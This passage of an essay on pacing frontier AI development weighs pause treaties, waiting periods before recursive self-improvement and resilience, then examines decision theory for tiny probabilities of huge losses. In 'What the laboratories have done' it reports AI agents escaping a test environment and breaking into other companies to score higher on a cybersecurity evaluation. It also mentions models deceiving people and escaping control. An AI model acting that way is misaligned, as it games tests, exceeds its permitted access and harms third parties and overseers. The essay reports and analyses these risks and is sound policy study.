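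Amodei does fairly well by this standard. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic, his company, wanted a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. But Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for somebody with no stake in the company to check Amodei's argument, though it does not refute the argument.

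Even a real rival justifies only limited haste. A laboratory with a three-month lead cannot cite its competitor as a reason to skip the first three months of testing.

### Stopping until superintelligence is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, have drafted a treaty to prevent this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several well-known models had already passed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of the leading AI chips of the time, worth about $500,000, outside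 a monitored building. The coalition would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful technology, end the American lead and make authoritarian control easier in some ways. They think a halt is justified despite these drawbacks, even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, because governments already regulate nuclear plants and other hazards strictly to guard against far smaller risks.

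Soares similarly argues, in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or above 90%. The comparison represents the danger fairly but understates the drawbacks of a ban on superintelligence. Commuters can usually take another road, whereas a ban might deprive sick people of a cure. And while nobody else can reopen a closed bridge, a ban would fail if one country ignored it.

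The strong version of the precautionary principle supports this ban most directly. Maximin does not favor the ban, because a secret project could still cause the catastrophe, so the worst case is equally bad with or without the treaty. The treaty does make that outcome less likely, which matters under expected utility and proportionate precaution but not under maximin.

Whether expected utility favors a decades-long halt depends on the risk and on whose lives count. If extinction is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the risk exceeds even Bostrom's 97% cut-off. In his simplest model, which counts only years of life for people now alive, the best wait is about a year and a half if the risk starts at 10% and research halves it every year. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer wait.

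A humble person might be drawn to the treaty because its drafters stress how little anyone understands about the inner workings of these systems. She might also doubt the near-certainty in the book's title, which the argument from a 10% risk does not require.

In October 2025 a broader group called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the full statement, which Scher and colleagues report was signed by tens of thousands of people.

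The condition about scientists puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does, though a broad consensus is a lower standard than certainty. The condition about the public has a different basis. If nearly all experts agreed that a system was safe but most people still refused it, the signers would wait, while someone maximizing expected utility would launch it unless she gave the refusal itself a large negative value. The signers' position fits better with a virtue ethicist's concern for the consent of people exposed to a risk.

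### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a more modest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes figures showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed at that point, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

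Nearly every approach supports this request, because it has little downside and adds an option. In the last column of the table, an agreement that stopped both laboratories would be worth 112 units more than delay. A one-in-ten chance of making that agreement possible is therefore worth about 11 units, slightly more than the loss from a year's delay if the system is safe. One signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, defended the preparations as "simply prudent", which fits Aquinas's view that prudence includes foresight.

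Soares thought the signers had softened their message to get more people to join them. He objected especially to the suggestion that better security and oversight would be enough, since he expects neither to work against a self-improving superintelligence. His objection is strong if the signers ask for nothing more, but weaker as an argument against asking for these measures, because the treaty he wants would also need them.

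In a September letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on all frontier laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### A waiting period for self-improving AI

Amodei's September essay uses the language of virtue more openly than most writing on AI policy. He says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", that the situation now requires even more prudence, and that it has sought a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast. Being a middle way does not in itself justify this approach, because Aristotle's mean is not a halfway point.

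He gives better reasons elsewhere. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and pause near the end.

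In November he set out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and outside testers would examine it. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. He also proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

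This plan fits proportionate precaution and the director's conditional delay. Expected utility supports it if the reduction in danger outweighs the losses from a short wait. Maximin does not support it, because catastrophe remains possible after 90 days.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, as if its developers were rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks careful choices can make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues quote his earlier estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilization. If *p*₂ is 10%, the laboratory in the release example should shelve its system unless *r* is above about 9%. His position therefore depends on care lowering the risk, and he offers more evidence that developers can increase the risk than that they can make it very small.

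Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that the risk can be made very small soon. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

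They also estimated that the wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain and come from a model that other forecasters might dispute. Still, judging by these estimates, Amodei's central proposal would probably delay automation by far less than the year or two he hopes for, unless the agency lengthened the wait.

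### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on slowing AI and more on helping society cope with it. They expect AI to improve quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they oppose protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central.

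In the release example, resilience would reduce the size of the harm rather than its probability. With *p*₂ at 2% and no rival, a laboratory maximizing expected utility would delay the release rather than shelve it if the harm fell from 10,000 units to less than about 4,400. Resilience also appeals to anyone who wants a policy that does acceptably well under many assumptions, because it helps against faults, misuse and rivals. It fits Aquinas's advice about chance harms too.

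The case for resilience depends on people having time to respond. Resilience would do little against a system that disabled its opponents within days. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is about to improve itself that fast, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. But the outside evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). These findings are compatible, since AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct, but they make it risky to rely on resilience alone.

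### What the laboratories have done

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to score higher in a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training. Every approach except the weak version of the precautionary principle would require stopping after a failure like this, and even the weak version would rule out the objection that the danger was unproven.

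Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It used the time to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one of them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

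The loss to Anthropic may be substantial, but the gain in time for everyone else is probably small. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The security work might matter more than the extra time.

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, but it waits 14 days instead of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. The Straits Times took this as a sign of pressure from investors. A kinder explanation is that a voluntary wait doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors, as a law would. Both may be true. Amodei says the period may grow, and a prudent company would state in advance what evidence would lengthen it.

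His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely has the same problem, because he does not say what would convince him. A promise to stop is worth more when outsiders can tell whether its conditions have been met, especially when the person making it would lose a lot by keeping it.

Embedded evaluators could ease part of the regulator's difficulty in checking someone else's judgement, because they can see how people in a company behave as well as what it publishes. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outsiders access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. They had begun work by November. In Amodei's description, they verify, report and help to assess, but do not decide whether to release a model.

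Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Keeping those models inside the companies and selling only products built with them would reduce misuse by outsiders. It would do much less to reduce the risk of a model escaping control, because the company would still be running the model. The people exposed to that risk would also know even less about it than they do now.

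### Precautions that most approaches share

People who disagree about bans and waiting periods often agree on what a laboratory should do next. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but would go much further. A laboratory maximizing expected utility tests its system because the result might change its decision. A laboratory following proportionate precaution tests to find out whether it can meet its safety target, and a humble developer tests because she knows she might be wrong. Strict maximin is the only approach under which a test has no value if some chance of disaster remains.

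The approaches also agree on releasing a system in stages that the laboratory can reverse. Suppose again that *p*₂ is 2% and there is no rival. After the year of testing, the laboratory gives the system to a small group of supervised users and withdraws it if a fault appears. If this trial caught more than about 56% of the remaining faults before they did lasting harm, going ahead would have a higher expected utility than shelving the system. A trial also lets the laboratory inform the first users and ask for their consent, which it cannot do with everyone on Earth. However, a trial would miss a fault in a system that behaves well until it has many users.

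Tests and trials only help if the company is prepared to stop a release. Someone must have the authority to stop it and be protected if they do, and the company must be able to survive the loss of income. Giving a government the power to block releases would provide some of this, as long as its officials understood the systems they were blocking. Lifland expects their decisions to involve disputed judgement calls, but still thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

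### What still divides them

How much a delay would harm people who are dying now is partly a question of fact. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 10 million people, or one in 800, would die during a two-month delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a simple count of lives favors the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. If two extra years cut that chance from 10% to 5%, each two months would lower it by about 0.4 points on average.

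A delay may harm patients less than it seems, because new drugs also need clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think people should work on making those trials faster. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Records of how quickly AI discoveries reach patients would help settle how much harm a delay does. If trials are the bottleneck, slowing AI by a few months would do patients little harm, and someone maximizing expected utility should accept a longer delay than if AI is already shortening the whole process. These records would hardly affect a follower of maximin or strong precaution, but a virtuous director would care about them a great deal, because she would have to justify the delay to the patients.

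The most useful evidence about racing would be how competitors respond when one company slows down. Amodei says that other companies become much more interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. The case for slowing down alone becomes stronger if rivals copy Anthropic's waiting period in the coming months, but if they use the time to overtake Anthropic, only an agreement or a law will slow the race.

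The same is true between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think inspectors could verify a joint halt because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A successful trial of such inspections would do more than assurances to weaken the argument that rivals would catch up, while discovering hidden training would strengthen it. The White House has agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest sign that the two governments can cooperate.

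Pollsters could find out whether people consent to a risk by giving people in many countries the main estimates of benefit and danger and asking what risk they would accept. No poll or other evidence can show whether a developer needs their consent. If most people accepted a 1% risk, Häggström's objection to Bostrom would be much weaker. If they refused, someone maximizing expected utility could still say that they had misjudged their own interests. A virtue ethicist would find it much harder to override them, and the signers of the October 2025 statement would not try to. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and points out that the public cannot decide without knowing what the companies are doing.

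People disagree about permanent halts more in theory than in the current debate, since the halts proposed in the treaty and the October 2025 statement are not meant to last forever. But a ban with an end condition becomes permanent if nobody can meet the condition. Another OpenAI employee who signed in July promised to resist "endless unachievable gates". Under maximin and strong precaution, a permanent halt is acceptable as long as a world without superintelligence is acceptable, but under expected utility it is acceptable only while the risk of going ahead outweighs what humanity gives up by waiting.

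How long a halt should last depends partly on progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If researchers could predict from tests how a system would behave in new situations, and kept being right as systems grew stronger, a halt would lose most of its justification. If ten years of serious work brought them no closer, even a person eager for AI's benefits would have reason to keep waiting. A prudent government would therefore decide before a halt began which results would end it, and set a date for reviewing them.

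## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses: the problem for expected utility

A catastrophe costs 10,000 units in the release example, a hundred times the benefit of a safe release. Someone who counts all future generations, as Bostrom did in 2003, would use a much larger figure. Suppose a catastrophe costs 10¹² units (a trillion), and the laboratory's tests are so good that *p*₂, the chance of a fault they would miss, is only one in a million. Delaying for a year then has an expected utility of

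0.999999 × 90 − 0.000001 × 10¹² ≈ −1,000,000

and shelving still has one of 0. A laboratory that maximizes expected utility therefore shelves a system that, after a year of testing, would almost certainly be safe. To justify going ahead, it would have to get *p*₂ below about one in 11 billion, which no year of testing could establish.

Many people put the risk from AI far above one in a million, and at those levels it is less surprising that maximizing expected utility means holding back. But it means holding back at any probability above zero, provided the harm is large enough. The same reasoning can also justify haste. If a year's delay had a one-in-a-million chance of depriving humanity of a future worth 10¹² units, avoiding the delay would be worth a million units.

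Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, takes an extreme case from Bostrom, who calculated that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who chose the lower risk would let 100,000 people die and would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

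### Pascal's mugging

A dishonest person could exploit this feature of expected utility. Suppose a stranger tells a woman he will use secret powers to cause vast suffering unless she gives him her wallet, which is worth 100 units of utility to her. She thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10¹⁵. If he threatens more than 10¹⁷ units of harm, she maximizes expected utility by handing it over. If she decides the chance is only one in 10³⁰, he can raise the threat above 10³² units.

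Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should live as if God exists because heaven would be worth more than anything they gave up. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky and Bostrom with the mugging version, which needs no infinite rewards. It also imagines someone mugging an AI built to make paperclips by threatening to rid the universe of paperclips. Such an AI might rewrite its utility function so that such threats no longer worked.

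The victim could reply that bigger threats are harder to believe. That protects her only if the probabilities she assigns fall at least as fast as the threats grow, which expected utility theory does not require. The problem comes from putting no limit on how bad a harm can be. If no harm could exceed 10¹² units, a threat with a probability of one in 10¹⁵ could never justify giving up more than a thousandth of a unit.

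### The devil's trades

Giving up expected utility does not remove the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties.

In their opening example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he offers another swap on the same terms. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

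| Trades | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet after 50,000 of them she has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. She can avoid this result only by refusing some trade or by denying that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The three properties are:

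- **Recklessness.** For any certain payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain payoff.
- **Timidity.** There are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. This is so however strictly one defines "slight".
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

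Russell and some others call recklessness "fanaticism". Both terms describe a ranking, and a careful person can have a reckless ranking without the vice of rashness.

The proof has the same structure as the story. If a ranking is not timid, there is some slight cut in probability, say 0.1%, for which a large enough increase in the payoff always compensates. We start with any certain payoff. In each round, we make this cut and raise the payoff until the new prospect is better than the old one. After *n* rounds the probability is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one in a million at round 13,809 and eventually below any positive number. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. The ranking is then reckless, because it places a tiny chance of an enormous payoff above the original certainty.

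The general proof allows the size of a slight cut to vary with the probability. Without a further condition, the cuts could shrink and never get past some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas prevent this by requiring that every probability be close to all those in some range around it, above and below, so that one cut can reach the threshold and the next can pass it.

Someone who rejects transitivity could pay for a series of swaps and end up with what they started with. Beckstead and Thomas leave discussion of this option to others, though they think their paradox gives people some reason to take it more seriously.

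### The same choice for losses

A laboratory worried about catastrophe needs the version for losses. A ranking is reckless about losses if, for any certain loss and any positive probability, some finite loss is so large that risking it at that probability is worse than the certain loss. A ranking is timid about losses if slightly reducing the probability of a loss is sometimes worth any increase in its size.

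The names are misleading, because being reckless about losses looks like extreme caution. Russell's example is a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. She is probably missing the party for nothing, but most people would understand why. Someone who is reckless about losses applies this reasoning to every probability, however small.

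The proof works the same way for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 1,000 units is worse than a certain loss of 100, a 99.8% chance of losing 10,000 is worse still, and so on until the chance is one in a million or smaller. So a laboratory that would risk a one-in-a-million catastrophe of any size for the sake of 90 units must be timid about losses or have non-transitive preferences. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for losses than for gains.

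### A limit on how bad things can be

In expected utility theory, a ranking is timid about losses exactly when disutility has a limit. If the disutility of any catastrophe is at most 10 million units, delaying has an expected utility of about 80 at a *p*₂ of one in a million, and the laboratory delays.

But as losses approach the limit, making them larger adds little disutility. Suppose the laboratory must choose between a 2% chance of a catastrophe that counts for 9.9 million units and a 1.97% chance of a far larger one. The first option has an expected disutility of 198,000. The second can have at most 197,000, so the laboratory should prefer it, even if the larger catastrophe would destroy a billion inhabited planets and the smaller only one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a limit to the value of extra years of happy life, and they doubt even more that additional years of suffering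 become less bad.

They also have an argument against timidity that does not depend on how it arises. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A modified version would save 10,000, except that in one out of every hundred cases where the original would have worked, it would save only 999. The modified version is clearly better. A further version that saves 100,000 people, or 998 in the bad case, is better still. After 1,000 such changes, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the enormous gain makes up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%. In at least one case of this kind, someone with a timid ranking must deny that the gain makes up for the drop.

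Timidity also makes decisions depend on events that nobody involved can affect. *Summary*, Francis's plain-language account of the paradox, gives an example. Suppose a timid person does not prefer a 10% chance of saving a trillion and 1,000 people to a 10.1% chance of saving 1,000. She then learns that in the 10% of cases where the larger rescue would succeed, a stranger in another galaxy will save 1,000 of these people whatever she does. Her choice is therefore between a 10% chance of saving a trillion people and a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000. The first is obviously better, and without the stranger she would prefer it, but she does not prefer it when the stranger may help.

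Even with a limit on value, expected utility can favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too. If they are right, the world's total value is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. But if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past, the total is far from the limit, and helping a few people would add a good deal. The utopians might therefore do better with a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

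Being unsure whether value has a limit does not help much either. Suppose the laboratory is 99% confident in the limit of 10 million and 1% confident that there is none. If it averages the two views, delaying scores

0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,900

and it shelves the system. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility must be reckless if she gives any credence at all to a reckless theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, likewise traces the problem to treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People who doubt, as van de Poel does, that scores from different moral theories are comparable have a reason to reject the averaging. They then need some other way to decide when they are unsure.

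### Changing the weights on probabilities

Buchak's risk-weighted theory makes the laboratory's problem worse, because it gives bad outcomes extra weight. Using the squares from her earlier example, delaying scores

−10¹² + 0.999999² × (10¹² + 90) ≈ −2,000,000

which is twice as bad as before. For gains, squaring turns a probability of one in a million into a weight of one in a trillion. That sounds like protection against long shots, but a prize a million times larger cancels it out. Unless utility also has a limit, the ranking is still reckless.

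The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton would ignore very small probabilities. The idea goes back at least to 1714, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that people treat such probabilities as zero. With a de minimis threshold of one in 100,000, the laboratory ignores *p*₂ and delays.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes of probability zero must also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities close to zero. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore outcomes with probabilities below a threshold, they may also ignore those below twice the threshold, then three times, until they may ignore everything. Smith's preferred version of the rule would not help the laboratory. In a choice with finitely many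 outcomes, it allows a threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome, so *p*₂ would still count.

Monton's reason is that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until they win. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for decisions about a person's own life. But in moral decisions, many people face similar choices, and together they may make enough of them for some long shots to succeed. Ignoring small risks of catastrophe can be dangerous for the same reason. If developers made 100,000 independent decisions and ignored a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

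A threshold also makes decisions depend on how finely people divide the outcomes. A 0.002% chance of a hidden fault in a laboratory is above the threshold of one in 100,000 (0.001%), but if the laboratory lists ten different kinds of fault, each with a 0.0002% chance, it can ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. The ten faults then count together, however the laboratory divides them.

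Even the repaired rule gives strange results near the threshold. Delaying scores about −10 million if *p*₂ is slightly above one in 100,000, but 90 if it is slightly below. The laboratory would therefore accept any increase in the size of the catastrophe in exchange for an immeasurably small drop in its probability, as long as the drop took it below the threshold. The rule also permits arguments based on probabilities just above the threshold, which are hardly more reasonable than those based on probabilities just below it.

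### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to derive the sensible recommendations of expected utility theory from a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists object to choosing dominant options.

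Tarsney's main example is a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Taken alone, it does not dominate doing nothing, because it gives a better chance of a result of at least +2 but a worse chance of a result of at least 0. This can change if the decider cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what that total is apart from her choice. For any level of total value, winning the gamble lifts the world to that level if the rest of the world falls short of it by up to two lives, while losing drops the world below that level if the rest of the world exceeds it by less than one life. If her uncertainty is spread widely and evenly enough, the first range always contains more probability than the second, because it is twice as wide. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching each level, so it dominates doing nothing.

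Tarsney argues that with enough background uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value stochastically dominate the alternatives and are therefore required. For tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes, dominance requires far more background uncertainty. Where there is too little, Tarsney permits either choice.

In the release example, whether shelving dominates delaying depends on how uncertain the laboratory is about the rest of the world. Delaying lifts the world over a given level if the rest of the world falls short of that level by up to 90 units and the system is safe. It drops the world below the level if the rest of the world exceeds it by less than 10¹² units and the system has the hidden fault. The second range is about 11 billion times wider than the first. If the laboratory's uncertainty covers many trillions of units and falls off gradually, this difference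 more than makes up for the one-in-a-million probability of the fault, so shelving dominates. If the uncertainty covers only a few million units, neither option dominates, and the laboratory may choose either.

People are extremely uncertain about the value of the universe, if only because they do not know how many planets have life. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is large enough to require accepting many long-shot gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion, and perhaps lower. A laboratory that accepts this estimate and values the whole universe may therefore still have to shelve a project over a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous loss. It can refuse only more extreme gambles, such as a mugger's promise that has a one in 10³⁰ chance of being true. Russell says Tarsney rejects fanaticism only half-heartedly, because he does not say that accepting those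 extreme gambles is worse than refusing them.

### Accepting the conclusion

One response to the serious problems with every repair is to accept recklessness, as Wilkinson does. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can save one life for certain by spending it on malaria nets. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and Wilkinson thinks she should fund it however small that chance is.

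He does not trust the feeling that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results give executives good reason to distrust their own sense that a 1% risk is negligible, but they are weaker evidence that anyone should stake a life on a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

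Wilkinson also argues that people who reject recklessness must accept one of two worse consequences. The first is that their ranking of options may change when every value is multiplied by the same number. Suppose *p*₂ is 1% and the harm is the original 10,000 units. Delaying scores about −11, so the laboratory chooses to shelve. If every value is multiplied by 100,000 but no harm can count for more than 10 million units, delaying scores about +8.8 million, and the laboratory goes ahead with the risk it rejected at lower stakes. The second consequence, which is the problem with thresholds, is that there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower is better than even the smallest prize at the higher.

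Wilkinson's last argument builds on Tarsney's result. Someone who rejects recklessness must sometimes refuse to call a risky option better than a safe one. But if she is uncertain enough about some unrelated matter, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, the risky option can stochastically dominate the safe one, and she must call it better. If years of research could tell her exactly what happened there, she would go back to saying that the risky option was no better, whatever she learned. She knows this in advance but cannot act on it until she has done the research. He finds this more absurd than recklessness itself.

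Recklessness also has strange consequences. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. The game is therefore better than any prize it can give, so a winner would always swap her prize for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless rankings in general lead to games like this, unless we give up an even more basic principle about choosing options that turn out at least as well in every case.

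They also show that a reckless person will normally prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. They imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on searching for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would keep searching as the evidence against it grew.

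Many theorists consider unbounded utilities irrational because they allow games with infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and assigns these games infinite values of different sizes, so that people can compare them. But tiny probabilities can still dominate decisions, because some games rank so far above others that any real probability above zero of playing the higher one is better than any chance of playing the lower. The method therefore requires giving up or restating von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

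### Russell's examination of the arguments

Russell is not persuaded by the arguments for recklessness, though he does not claim to know that recklessness is false. The argument about distant galaxies relies on a principle he calls separability, which says that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when the same distant events are added to both. He shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

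Let *W* be a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives. Let *X* and *Y* be games with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each prize (1, 3, 7, ...). *W* is better than either. By separability, two copies of *W*, one here and one in another galaxy, are better than *X* here and *Y* there.

An extra coin toss can link the games. If the coin lands heads, *X* gives 1 life and *Y* gives one less than twice the result of *W*. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap results. Each still has the right probabilities, but their total is always twice the result of *W*, the same as two copies of *W*. Separability therefore implies that two copies of *W* are better than *X* and *Y* together, which is impossible because the two options always turn out equally well.

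The Indus Valley argument has a similar defect. Wilkinson assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever a person learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that recklessness is false, so Wilkinson's premises contradict each other. Weaker versions of both principles avoid the contradictions and still support recklessness, but Russell thinks almost any reason to believe the weaker versions is also a reason to believe the stronger ones. His proofs weaken Wilkinson's case more than they support the alternatives, because the limits on value that would avoid these contradictions are strange too.

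Suppose someone gives *n* happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Zero lives have a utility of −1, one life has −½, and no number of lives takes the total above 0, so she never chases tiny chances of utopia. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes her ranking, so her choices don't depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. But if she extends the formula to losses, each further unit doubles the harm, and a loss of 40 units has a utility of about −10¹². Russell proves that, under several plausible conditions including this indifference to a fixed background, a ranking must be reckless about gains, losses or both. A laboratory could therefore reject every long-shot argument for racing to superintelligence and still have to shelve its system because of a one-in-a-million fault.

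## Whether practical judgement handles small probabilities better

People were dismissing far-fetched dangers, often sensibly, long before anyone proposed a formula for doing so. Judgement might therefore handle small probabilities better than expected utility and its modified versions do. Maximin doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a catastrophe with a probability of one in a trillion as much weight as a likely one. Precaution and virtue ethics both allow people to treat remote dangers differently from likely ones.

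### The doomsday scenario argument

In the 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some people feared that an altered bacterium would escape and start an unstoppable epidemic. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich examined what he called the "doomsday scenario" argument for banning the research. According to this argument, no one can show that the probability of such an epidemic is zero. Because the epidemic might destroy the human species, no benefit could justify the risk, and all the research should stop.

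Stich accepts that the epidemic is possible but rejects the conclusion. The conclusion requires the moral principle that people should prohibit anything that might lead to such a catastrophe, and this principle would end almost all science. The next compound a chemist makes could be a carcinogen far deadlier than plutonium, and a pollination experiment could produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. Some people did argue this way, including a trade union spokesman whom Stich quotes as saying that if a disaster had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people must assume that it would occur.

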